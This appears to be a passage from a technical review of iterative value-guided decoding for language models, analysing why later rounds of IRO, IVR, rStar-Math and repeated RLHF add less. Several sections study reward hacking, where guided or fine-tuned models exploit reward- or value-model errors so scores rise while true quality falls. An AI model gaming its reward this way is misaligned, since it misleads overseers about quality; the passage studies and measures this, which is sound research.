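Later rounds could add little because good answers are already common or because the value model's errors obscure the remaining differences between answers, among other reasons. The remedy depends on the cause. More training data would reduce the value model's errors, but it wouldn't help if the base model couldn't generate better answers.

Gains don't have to shrink from the start. Suppose an answer depends on a single choice, which the base model gets right 10% of the time. A right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each answer's value is its reward, so every value model is exact. If a decoder samples from the tilted policy with summed value models, each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7. The table shows how often the answer is right.

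| | Base model | Round one | Round two | Round three | Round four | Round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 in every round | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| β of 1, 2 and 2.5 | 10% | 23% | 33% | 43% | | |

With a constant β, the gain grows from 13 points in round one to 24 in round three before shrinking. The second row uses the βs that IRO used for general instructions, which give gains of 13 points in the first round and about 10 in each of the next two. If each new value model replaced the last, as in IVR, the success rate would stay at 23% after round one, because the second value model would be identical to the first.

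Suppose that in beam search the base model proposes sixteen answers, each with a 10% chance of being right. At least one is right with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and an exact value model picks a right one. A second exact value model ranks the answers the same way, so the success rate is 81% in every round. Adding value models makes tilting stronger, but it helps beam search only if it changes which candidates rank first. IRO and IVR both report their round-by-round results with beam search, so this probably explains part of why their gains are concentrated in the early rounds.

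### Little room left

In the example, gains eventually shrink because the success rate can't exceed 100%. On general instructions, IRO's guided 8B model was still far from a 100% win rate after three rounds, losing more than half of its comparisons with GPT-4. The real limit could be much lower than 100%, though, because even the best answers that the base model can write may lose many of those comparisons.

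When Zhang and colleagues used more candidates at each step of the search, rewards and win rates generally rose, on both summaries and general instructions. The base model could therefore produce better answers than a search with sixteen candidates usually found. This doesn't show that a better value model would have found those answers with sixteen candidates.

A direct test would sample thousands of unguided answers to each test prompt and have a held-out judge pick the best one. If lack of room for improvement were the cause, gains would stop on prompts where the guided answer was already about as good as that best answer, and continue on the others. Neither the IRO paper nor the IVR paper reports this comparison.

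### Smaller steps by design

IRO's increasing βs give the second value model half the weight of the first, and the third 40% of it. To estimate how much of the slowdown this explains, one can treat a win against GPT-4 like a right answer in the example. The first round raised the 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 30.7% to 41.1%. If the next two value models had differed from the first only in weight, the win rate would have reached 46.6% and then 51.1%. It reached only 42.2% and 43.1%, so the slowdown was much sharper than the βs would explain.

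The conclusion reverses if the starting point is best-of-16, which has a win rate of 39.6%. The first value model then adds so little that the same calculation predicts win rates of 41.8% and 42.4%, slightly below the actual results. On this comparison, later rounds did better than expected from their reduced weights.

Both calculations assume that IRO follows the tilting formula, which its decoder doesn't. Zhang and colleagues leave the base model's log-probability out of the score, on the grounds that the base model has already taken it into account by proposing the candidates. After two rounds, the score is

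V_0/β_0 + V_1/β_1

Doubling both βs halves every score, so the ranking doesn't change. The βs therefore control only the relative weight of each value model, not how strongly the search selects. If the first β is 1, setting the second to 2 gives the second model a third of the total weight, and setting it to 0.6 gives it 62.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested several values of the second β while keeping the first at 1. On summaries, they tried five values from 1 to 2, and 1 gave the highest win rate. The best value could be lower, since they tried nothing below 1. On general instructions, they tried values from 0.6 to 2.5, and those between 1.5 and 2 gave the best results.

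Giving the second value model more weight made results on general instructions worse, which suggests that cautious steps weren't holding back the second round, although the test was small enough that the differences could be chance. On summaries, the main experiment used a β of 1 in all three rounds, so smaller steps can't explain any slowdown there. They can't explain a slowdown in IVR either, because its guidance doesn't get weaker from round to round.

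The preference for a larger β on general instructions may instead mean that the second value model was less accurate. If two models estimate the same quantity with unrelated errors, the best average weights each model in inverse proportion to its error variance. Weighting the first model twice as heavily would then be best if the second had twice the error variance. This is only a rough guide, because the two models learn values for different policies.

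### Labels that stop changing

Once the guided policy changes little between rounds, few labels remain for another round to correct. The new answers resemble those from the previous round, so the new value model learns mostly the same values as the old one. This also happens in the two-token example when each value model is exact and replaces the previous one.

The size of the correction has a simple limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing from one policy to another can change a prefix's value by at most

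√(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence between the two policies over the rest of the answer. If a round moves the policy by a divergence of only 0.02, no label can change by more than 0.1 on average.

To test whether the labels have stopped changing, researchers could have the last two guided policies complete each of a set of prefixes a hundred times. If the average rewards for each prefix match, the two rounds have the same training target. Researchers could then combine completions from both rounds without mixing incompatible labels, and another round would only add more data. If the averages still differ but results don't improve, something other than unchanging labels must be preventing improvement.

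No such measurement exists for IRO or IVR. If the labels had settled, we would expect a small third-round gain like the one in IVR's dialogue experiment, because IVR probably replaces its value model and collects data at a constant β. In theory, the labels could take as many rounds to settle as the answer has tokens, but they would settle sooner if only a few tokens had much effect on the reward.

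### Errors as large as the differences

A fairly inaccurate value model can still tell a good opening from a terrible one, but it needs much more accuracy to choose between two good ones. Suppose the estimates for two candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how often the value model picks the better candidate and how much value this adds on average over picking at random.

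| True difference in value | Picks the better candidate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.006 |

When the difference is a tenth as large, the gain is about a seventy-fifth as large. The first value model already handles the large differences, so mostly small ones remain for later models.

If this is the main cause, training the second value model on several times as many answers should restore the gains. It wouldn't help if the base model couldn't produce better answers. Zhang and colleagues found that first-round value models guided decoding much better when trained on more answers, so errors did hurt decoding in at least that round. They didn't repeat the test in later rounds.

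Averaging several value models, as IRO does, can cancel some of their errors. *StaQ* (2025) tested this in two small control problems, Pendulum and MountainCar, where a program can calculate the exact values. As training went on, the largest error of a weighted average of recent value functions fell below that of the newest function alone. According to the paper, successive value functions often learn from overlapping data, which makes their errors more alike and leaves less to cancel. IRO collects new answers in each round, but its warm starts could also make the errors more alike.

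### IRO's convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far IRO can fall short of the best possible policy, π*. Let J be a policy's average reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens and r_max the highest reward. After T rounds with m answers each, the best round, t₀, satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_t₀) ≤ 2·H·r_max·√(log T · log C / T) + 2·H·r_max·√((C/m) · log(T|F|/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. |F| is the number of functions the value model could represent, and C measures how well the base model covers the best policy's answers. The theorem requires β to grow with the square root of the round number.

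The first term comes from taking a limited number of steps. Apart from the logarithm, it falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work proved a faster rate of 1/T for a constant β. Even at that rate, the limit would fall by half of its first-round value in the second round, by a sixth in the third and by a twelfth in the fourth. But such limits describe the worst case, so actual gains need not shrink every round. In the one-choice example, they grow for three rounds.

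The second term comes from errors in the value models. It rises slightly as rounds are added, because it depends on log T, and only more answers per round reduce it. The version in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of 256 under the square root, which makes the term about sixteen times as large.

The theorem has little bearing on two or three rounds. The quantity √(log T / T) is 0.59 at T = 2, 0.61 at T = 3 and 0.59 at T = 4, so the limit doesn't improve over the rounds that people run. The limit is also very loose. In the summarisation experiment, where answers had at most 53 tokens, the first term would stay above r_max, the largest possible shortfall, until about round 330,000, even if C were only 10.

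The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each round improves on the last. The proof bounds a weighted average of the shortfalls in all rounds, and the best round can't be worse than that average. Because the best round may not be the last, a developer would need a reliable measure of quality to know which one to keep.

One step of the proof has a gap. By a standard least-squares result, a value model trained on enough answers has a small average error on text similar to its training data. From the second round on, that text comes from the guided policy, but the proof gives the result for text from the base model without showing how errors on the two kinds of text are related.

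The difference can be large. In the two-token example, *ad* is common without guidance but rare after one round, so a second value model could be badly wrong about it and still have a small average error on its own training data.

One way to repair the proof is to assume that every guided policy, not only the base model, covers the best policy's answers. This could strengthen the result. In the example, the best policy always writes *ac*. The base model writes it 10% of the time, so C is 10, but the first guided policy writes it 37% of the time, which lowers C to 2.7. However, the assumption could fail, because guidance with poor values may steer the model away from the best answers.

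*Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) solves the same problem differently. POLITEX is an older reinforcement-learning method whose policy, like IRO's, depends on the sum of all earlier value estimates. In the enhanced version, a fixed exploratory policy acts for a while, the program takes one random action, and then the current policy takes over. Every round's errors can therefore be measured under one known policy. The equivalent for IRO would be to have the base model write the opening of each training answer and the guided policy finish it. The error on the base model's text would then be small, as the proof requires, but the value model would train on fewer openings written by the guided policy.

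Older theory on repeated improvement, developed for POLITEX, also treats limited training and inaccurate values as separate sources of loss. It measures regret, the total reward lost over T steps of interaction compared with the best policy. According to *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX*, the original regret bound grows as T^(3/4) + T·ε₀, where ε₀ is the part of the value error that more data doesn't remove. Dividing by T gives a bound on the average loss per step that scales as T^(−1/4) + ε₀. As T grows, the first term shrinks very slowly and the second stays the same.

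*Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) lowers the regret bound to √T by analyzing the error in the running average of the value functions, rather than in each one. This requires the average to become steadily more accurate as rounds accumulate. The result supports IRO's choice to keep its old value models, provided their errors aren't all alike.

Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, also treat repeated steps with a KL penalty as averaging past value functions. They point out that the penalty compares each policy only with the previous one, so it vanishes once the policy stops changing. The final policy is therefore deterministic. Likewise, in the one-choice example, the success rate approaches 100%, and once right answers are common, each round changes the policy less than the one before.

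### Answers the base model rarely proposes

The constant C in the IRO theorem is the largest factor by which the best policy's probability of writing a prefix exceeds the base model's. If there is one best answer and the base model writes it once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000. If that answer is 53 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of one half, C is 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. The second term of the theorem would then be useless unless the number of training answers were even larger.

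Sampling settings can make C infinite. Zhang and colleagues sample only from the base model's 50 most probable tokens, and on general instructions they also exclude the least probable tokens that together make up 10% of the probability. If the best answer contains an excluded token, the base model can't generate it, and the theorem can apply only to the best answer the model can generate with these settings.

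More rounds don't solve this for beam search, because the base model proposes the candidates in every round. If it gets a single choice right once in a thousand attempts, the chance that any of sixteen candidates is right is 1.6%, however many value models rank them. Sampling from the exact tilted policy at β = 1 with summed value models would raise the chance of the right choice above 50% after seven rounds, but only if the decoder scored the right token each time.

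Better values from later rounds can still lead to answers that the base model almost never completes, as long as it proposes each correct next step fairly often. For example, if an answer needs four correct chunks, each with a 10% chance, the base model writes the whole answer once in 10,000 attempts, so best-of-16 finds it only 0.16% of the time. A search that keeps the best of sixteen candidates after each chunk finds it 44% of the time if the values are exact.

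Liu and colleagues list IVR's dependence on the base model as a limitation. In one experiment, they trained a value model on answers from a 3-billion-parameter base model and used it to guide that model and two others on general instructions. The average rewards in the table show how much this dependence can matter.

| | 1B base model | 3B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −7.71 | 1.56 | 7.67 |
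| Guided | 3.78 | 13.34 | 20.42 |
| Gain | 11.49 | 11.78 | 12.75 |

Guidance improved the base models by similar amounts, so the differences between them remained. Even with guidance, the smallest model scored lower than the largest did without it. A value model trained on the smallest model's own answers might have helped it more, so the experiment doesn't establish how much guidance can improve that model.

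If improvement stops because the base model rarely proposes good candidates, changing the proposals should restart it. Researchers could test this by keeping the last round's value model and sampling more candidates, raising the sampling temperature or using a stronger base model. If training a new value model helps more than any of these changes, proposals weren't the main obstacle.

Rare prefixes are also where value models are least accurate. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a bound that shows the effect of stronger guidance. It applies to methods with a fixed target, such as Q♯, and limits the total variation distance between the guided policy and the ideal one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The distance is at most

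½ · e^(2B) · √(sum over steps of the average squared value error)

where B is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, divided by β. The values in the formula are also divided by β. The average error is measured on the base model's own text.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of the square root is 3.7 at β = 1 but about 11,000 at β = 0.2. A value model can have a tiny average error on the base model's text and still be very wrong about a few rare prefixes, which strong guidance can make common. Training on guided text reduces this risk, and that is a reason to run a second round even when the first value model looks accurate.

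### One step of improvement in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try out actions itself. Most methods alternate many times between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) found that improving the policy only once often works better.

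Their one-step method estimates the values of the policy that produced the recordings, then improves on that policy once, with a KL penalty for departing from it. This is close to the first round of IRO or IVR. They compared it with a method that repeats both steps several times, training fully each time, and another that alternates between them after every small update. The table averages their results over three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is roughly the level of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert.

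| Source of the recordings | One step | Several full steps | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Moderately skilled and expert policies | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random behaviour | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, reached a similar conclusion with a different algorithm. On some of the same tasks, estimating the values only once was competitive with methods that estimate them repeatedly, and sometimes better.

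Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repetition failed. The first is that the recordings contain little information about policies that behave very differently from the one that produced them. A strong KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, but then the new values are hardly more useful than the original ones. With a strong penalty, all three methods performed about equally. This result, from robots rather than language models, is direct evidence that small steps can make later value estimates nearly redundant.

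The second reason is that repeated improvement exploits the same errors again and again. If an action looks too good in the recordings, the improved policy chooses it more often. The next value estimate comes from the same recordings and starts from the previous estimate, so it repeats the error and spreads it to earlier states. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that when the errors are the same in every round, they act like an extra reward:

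estimated value = true value + value of the errors that the policy will collect

Each round of improvement moves the policy further toward actions whose values are overestimated. In a small grid-world experiment, one cell had a reward of 1 and many others had noisy rewards that averaged −0.5. Some bad cells looked good by chance in the 100 recorded runs, and repeated improvement drew the policy toward them. The policy had the highest true value after just one improvement step. In one robot task, value estimates trained on separate data didn't have the same upward bias, which supports this explanation.

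Repeating the improvement step helped when the recordings came from random behaviour. These recordings cover more of the possible actions, and the policy behind them is so poor that one step can't improve it much. When the researchers mixed in some recordings from a moderately skilled policy, the one-step method soon did better.

A base model for guided decoding is usually more like the moderately skilled policy. It already writes reasonable answers, so its values are a useful guide and one round can achieve a lot. IRO and IVR also generate new answers in every round, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that new data prevents the repeated exploitation of errors. Their results therefore give reason to expect small later gains in guided decoding, rather than a decline like the one in the table.

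### A reward that stops tracking quality

Training on new answers can correct the value model's errors, but not the reward model's. The same reward model scores every round, so an answer it scores too highly in one round will also be scored too highly in the next. Its errors therefore act as an extra reward that doesn't change between rounds. Repeated improvement went wrong in the grid world under this same condition.

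Suppose that in the one-choice example, one answer in a thousand is worthless but has a flaw that makes the reward model score it 2. Right answers still score 1 and other wrong answers 0. The table shows the cumulative effect of successive rounds at β = 1 with exact value models.

| | Base model | Round one | Round two | Round three | Round four | Round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10% | 23% | 44% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
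| Overrated answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 12% | 32% | 58% |
| Average reward | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.56 |

The overrated answers have little effect in the first two rounds, slow the improvement in the third, and make the results worse after that. The average training reward still rises by about 0.35 a round, so it can't be used alone to decide when to stop.

Beam search is less exposed to overrated answers in this example. With sixteen candidates, an overrated answer appears among them 1.6% of the time, and that rate stays the same in every round. Best-of-N has a similar limit, because it can make an answer at most N times as likely as under the base model. The limit is weaker in a longer search, since the decoder selects again after every chunk.

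Sriraman and Block assume that the reward model is accurate on pairs of typical answers from the base model. This is reasonable for best-of-N with a moderate N, but each round of guidance can make the answers less typical. They also describe a version of best-of-N that penalises candidates the base model is unlikely to write, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows. IRO and IVR have no comparable guarantee for additional rounds.

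Errors in the reward model don't explain why gains shrank in IVR's dialogue results. Those errors would let the training reward keep rising while a held-out judge's scores levelled off or fell, but the training reward itself rose by only about 0.05 in the third round. In IVR's summary experiment, some older methods lost reward under strong guidance. The same reward model trained their value models and scored the results, so its errors can't explain the loss, though errors in the value models can.

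IRO's summaries don't fit the pattern either, because two held-out judges gave them higher scores in every round. The general-instruction results are less clear, because the 70B model's length-controlled win rate barely changed in the third round and Zhang and colleagues don't report the training reward for each round. If the training reward rose as much in the third round as in the second, a likely explanation would be that the method was exploiting the reward model. If the reward levelled off too, the cause would more likely be the value models or the base model's proposals.

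## When the language model is also trained between rounds

Training the language model can improve the candidates it proposes, which a value model can't do. Developers with access to the weights can fine-tune the language model on answers it wrote under guidance, then train a new value model for the fine-tuned version. The next round of guided decoding then selects from better candidates.

In the earlier example, the base model makes the right choice once in a thousand attempts, and a search over sixteen candidates gets it right 1.6% of the time. If the language model learned to copy the guided answers exactly, it would be right 1.6% of the time without guidance, and sixteen of its candidates would include a right one 23% of the time. After another round of copying, sixteen candidates would include a right one 98% of the time. Each round multiplies the effective number of candidates by sixteen,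 so the third search is equivalent to best-of-4,096 from the original model. Real copying is less exact, partly because a thousand guided answers from the first round would contain only about sixteen right ones to learn from.

Training the language model to copy the guided policy also stores the guidance in its weights. In the two-token example, a language model that copied the first-round guided policy exactly would get the same average reward as that policy, 0.55, without needing guidance. Guiding this model with an exact new value model at β = 0.2 raises the average reward to 0.96 and gives exactly IRO's second-round policy. The retrained language model needs only the new value model to produce this policy, while IRO needs two.

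The old value model is now out of date because it still puts the value of *a* at 0.2 instead of 0.97. If it guided the new language model, only 27% of answers would start with *a*, and the average reward would fall to 0.49, lower than without guidance.

### Self-distilled twisted sequential Monte Carlo

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) adds language model training to the sampler of Zhao and colleagues, which generates many answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In the test, a small model continues the opening "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target favours toxic stories, which the original model rarely writes. The reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the story is toxic, with β = 0.1.

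Rejection sampling was used to measure how rare such stories are. Each story sampled from the original model was accepted with probability exp(r/β), which gives exact samples from the target. Only 0.06% were accepted, about one in 1,700. The accepted stories had an average toxicity of 0.91, compared with 0.01 for unguided ones.

The training loop has five steps:

1. Train a twist function, which does the job of a value model, for the original language model.
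2. Generate stories with the language model and the twist, 100 at a time.
3. Fine-tune the language model to make those stories more probable.
4. Train a new twist for the new language model.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 needs a correction. The target is the original model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Applying the same factor to a model that already favours toxic stories would move the target further in each generation, much as IRO's policy keeps moving. Kim and colleagues therefore multiply each story's factor by

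p_0(story) / p_m(story)

where p_0 is its probability under the original model and p_m its probability after m generations of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes a story ten times as likely, its factor falls to a tenth. The target stays fixed, as in Q♯. If the language model ever matched the target, all stories would have the same corrected factor and the twist would have nothing left to do.

The samples moved closer to the target in toxicity and variety with each generation, and later generations produced toxic stories with fewer running in parallel. The KL divergence from the target to the twist-guided model, measured before any copying of promising stories, fell from 7.971 for the original pair to 7.030 after one generation, and only slightly further, to 7.016, after two.

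That plateau is far from the target, where the divergence would be zero. The unguided original model may have been closer. Its divergence from the target is −log(0.0006), or 7.4, plus the average of r/β over the target's stories. Given how toxic those stories are, that average is −0.9 or lower, so the total is at most about 6.5, assuming both figures cover stories of the same length. The divergence in this direction is large if a model almost never writes some of the target's stories, even if those it does write are very toxic. The learned twists may have narrowed the range of stories too much, and the sampler's copying step can't restore stories missing from the proposals.

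Each generation replaced both the language model and the twist, so these results don't separate their contributions.

### Repeated RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then fine-tunes a language model to score highly with it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers repeat the whole process. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, so the experimenters could check true quality at any time. Each of four rounds went as follows:

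1. The current language model, with 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learns from the comparisons. It has a fresh start in every round.
4. PPO fine-tunes the language model against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the language model in step 4. Restarting from the base model, which has had no RLHF, discards the fine-tuning from previous rounds. Continuing from the latest model keeps all of it, and interpolation keeps part of it by averaging the weights from the start and end of the previous round.

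Restarting was the most robust approach. The models that continued from the latest weights exploited the reward model's errors again in round two. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, and their output became less varied. Restarted models that combined data in the same way improved in every round. Interpolation also improved steadily, but it didn't catch up with restarting, and the worst runs didn't recover with it. Restarting is less flexible, however, because no round can build on earlier fine-tuning, so the model can improve only as much as one training run allows.

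For most methods, the gains became small after about three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four. The gains may have shrunk partly because later rounds added proportionally less data. In the best-performing version, which pooled the comparisons from all rounds, the second round doubled the data but the fourth added only a third. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports a similar plateau in a geospatial reasoning system, where the last of six rounds added 0.18 points on validation questions and 0.52 on test questions. A further experiment that doubled the training data at each round suggested that the fixed pool of questions had caused the plateau.

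The result on starting points is encouraging for guided decoding, which doesn't change the base model's weights and so can't build up damage in them. IVR is more like restarting because it always guides the original base model, whereas each round of IRO builds on the previous guided policy, which is more like continuing. The failure of continued training is therefore a reason for caution about running IRO for many rounds, although its summaries kept improving over three rounds according to held-out judges.

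Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from all rounds, much as IRO sums its value models. This brought no significant gain over using the latest reward model alone. By round four, though, averaging the larger reward models came close to the results of pooling the data.

Other findings from repeated RLHF don't transfer to value models, because repeated RLHF also retrains the reward model. New gold judgements correct the reward model's errors in each round, which the new value models in IRO and IVR can't do. Pooling data across rounds is also safer in repeated RLHF, because a judgement that one finished answer is better than another stays true whichever model wrote the answers. The success of pooling in repeated RLHF therefore supports pooling in Q♯, whose old labels also stay valid, more than in IRO or IVR.

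In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrain the reward model without new judgements. After fine-tuning the language model, they assume that its new answers are better than its old ones and train the reward model on those pairs, dropping any where the existing reward model strongly disagrees. The length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first round and 54.1% after the second, so the two gains were about as large. Three rounds of DPO without reward model updates added 10.5, 9.8 and 3.8 points.

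Updating the reward model explains only part of that difference, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after its first round, before the first reward model update. Its assumption that each round improves the answers becomes riskier as the language model improves, because a round that made answers worse would teach the reward model to prefer the worse answers.

### Separating the two contributions in mathematics

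When both models change, a better final score could come from either. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects most clearly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and a value model of the same size over four rounds. In each round, a tree search writes solutions to 747,000 mathematics problems step by step, with Python code for each step, and discards steps whose code fails to run. Steps that often lead to correct answers get high scores. The language model learns from the two best correct solutions to each problem. The value model learns to rank high-scoring steps above low-scoring ones rather than to predict an average reward.

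Guan and colleagues tested the language models alone, each of the four value models with the first round's language model, and each round's language model with the value model from the same round. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks, MATH and the harder Olympiad Bench. Guided results use eight searched solutions per problem.

| Benchmark and system | Round one | Round two | Round three | Round four |
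|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, language model alone | 69.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| MATH, new value model, first language model | 75.2 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| MATH, both new | 75.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Olympiad, language model alone | 34.7 | 39.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Olympiad, new value model, first language model | 35.7 | 52.7 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| Olympiad, both new | 35.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 65.3 |

Better value models account for most of the improvement in guided results. Between rounds one and four, the guided score on MATH rose 14.2 points when both models were updated and 11.8 points when only the value model was replaced. On Olympiad Bench, the gains were 29.6 and 25.8 points. The final language model scored 8.8 points higher than the first on MATH when tested alone, but only 2.4 points higher when the final value model guided both, because search with the earlier model already found many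 of the answers that the better one could write unaided.

The rows with a fixed language model resemble the setup in IRO and IVR, and their gains also shrink. Successive value models added 8.9, 1.1 and 1.8 points on MATH, and 17.0, 6.8 and 2.0 on Olympiad Bench. These gains can't come from exploiting a reward model, because the measure is whether the final answer is correct.

The large jump in round two is partly due to a poor first round. A different language model, with 236 billion parameters, wrote the first round's data, and the search made only eight passes per problem instead of sixteen, which left the step scores unreliable. The value models' gains also can't be fully separated from the language models' gains, because each value model started from the weights of that round's language model, and later ones learned from solutions written by better language models. If the language model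 had never changed, the later value models might have improved less.

With each round, the search reached more answers that had once been rare. It solved 21% of the Olympiad-level training problems in round one, 56% in round two, 62% in round three and 81% in round four. The last increase came partly because Guan and colleagues gave unsolved problems up to 128 more passes.

rStar-Math also seems to restart its language model each round. The fourth-round model has exactly the same scores as the original model fine-tuned directly on the fourth round's solutions. That doesn't always work. *SEEA-R1*, a system for agents that act in an environment, combines tree search with reinforcement learning, and *SEEA-R1* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a fixed starting model on data from later rounds did not steadily improve it. The model that wrote the data did keep improving. The suggested explanation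 is that the data had become tailored to its author.

### Agents and exploited value models

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a language model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each of three rounds, the language model played 10,000 games, and a value model learned how often each action led to success. Fine-tuning then taught the language model to prefer actions the value model rated highly. Both models had 3 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on new games, with and without a value model choosing among sixteen actions at each turn.

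| | Original model | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.9% | 73.9% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| With a value model | 67.9% | 84.3% | 88.8% | 91.0% |

The language model gained the most in round two, unlike in most of the other experiments. Choudhury suggests that the second value model was better for training the language model because its own training games included more successes. The gains from choosing among sixteen actions were 3.0, 10.4, 3.0 and 2.9 points. With 134 test games, a gain of 3 points means four more successes, so only the 10.4-point gain is large.

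The table shows how much a value model adds to each language model, but it doesn't compare old and new value models on the same language model. It does give a hint about staleness, because after round one the value model in the second row was trained on the previous language model's games, and it helped the new language model more than it had helped the old one.

Fine-tuning the language model against a value model can exploit the value model's errors more thoroughly than ranking a few candidates can. In one run, the value model's scores kept rising while the success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%. Several value models trained on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. Choudhury limits the problem by keeping each new language model close to the previous one and retraining the value model between rounds.

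### How much staleness costs

In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested an old value model directly. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on programming problems for two rounds, without using a value model. They also trained one value model on searches by the original language model and another on searches by the fine-tuned language model. The table gives scores out of 100 on 500 programming problems.

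| | No value model | Original value model | Final value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 11.8 | 41.5 | not reported |
| Final language model | 56.5 | 63.0 | 64.2 |

The old value model still added 6.5 points to the final language model's score, and refreshing it added another 1.2. Refreshing also added 1.0 point on each of four other benchmarks, including mathematics and science questions that neither value model had trained on. In the TS-LLM experiments, too, an old value model remained useful after the language model changed.

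Staleness was much more harmful in the two-token example, where it reversed the order of *a* and *b*. Guidance depends on how candidates compare with one another, and in programming those comparisons may change less than the values do. A stronger model is more likely to finish any half-written program correctly, but its chances are still lower if the first half contains a mistake.

The table also shows that the gains from fine-tuning and guidance overlap. A matching value model added 29.7 points to the original language model but only 7.7 to the final one. This agrees with rStar-Math, where fine-tuning helped less once a good value model was guiding the search.

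A value model can also become outdated while the language model is training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, describe APIVIS, which trains a language model on a mixture of direct and value-guided solutions but never updates the value model. They prove that if every value estimate is within ε of the true value for the current language model, guidance at K points in an answer can lower the average reward by at most 2Kε. With ten guided points and errors of up to 0.05, this limit is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an outdated value model.

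A 4-billion-parameter model trained with APIVIS nevertheless solved 40.0% of problems on average across four benchmarks, compared with 36.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, though each figure comes from a single training run. The paper also reports how well the value model ranked candidates on 35 validation problems near the end of training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the value model's top-ranked candidate beat the average candidate by 3.9 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage was zero, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Because these checks cover two different models, both late in training, they don't show whether the ranking had deteriorated. The paper proposes using such checks to decide when the value model needs another round.

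Some systems update the two models together. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model alongside a model that judges individual steps. On ALFWorld, updating the judge instead of keeping it fixed raised success from 51.1% to 55.6% on familiar kinds of task and from 59.3% to 61.8% on unfamiliar ones. This comparison isolates the benefit of updating the judge during training, but it doesn't measure the benefit of each round.

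*A Generalist Value Model for Any Policy at State Zero* (2026) proposes a way to avoid retraining the value model each time the language model changes. The value model takes information about the current language model's abilities as input, so its predictions can change as the language model does. However, it makes these predictions before the answer begins, and guided decoding would need them for unfinished answers.

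## Another round compared with more data or more search

Instead of running another round, a developer could use the same computation to train the current value model on more answers or to search more widely during decoding. The published tests are a reason to try both first. In IRO's first round, eight times as much training data raised the win rate over best-of-16 by 11 points on a small test, whereas the 8B model's second and third rounds together added less than 2 points on the full benchmark. Neither the IRO paper nor the IVR paper compares another round with an alternative that uses the same amount of computation.

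### What a round costs

For IVR's dialogue experiment, Liu and colleagues estimate the computation per training batch at 0.25 × 10¹⁵ operations for FUDGE and VAS, 2.00 × 10¹⁵ for IVR and 4.00 × 10¹⁵ for DPO. They don't show the calculation, but the ratios match what you get by counting only training. IVR trains on four answers per prompt in each of two rounds, which takes eight times as much computation as training on one answer in one round. DPO takes sixteen times as much because it trains a model eight times as large on two answers per prompt.

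If so, the estimates leave out generation, which can take more compute than training a small value model. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per parameter to process or generate a token and six to train on it. The table applies this rule to the 8-billion-parameter base models in both papers. Its figures are in billions of operations per token of each answer kept for training, ignoring the prompt.

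| | IRO, round one | IRO, round two | IRO, round three | IVR, round one | IVR, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 16 | 256 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| Running value models | 0 | 224 | 448 | 0 | 12 |
| Scoring answers | 14 | 224 | 224 | 2 | 2 |
| Training the value model | 420 | 420 | 420 | 12 | 12 |
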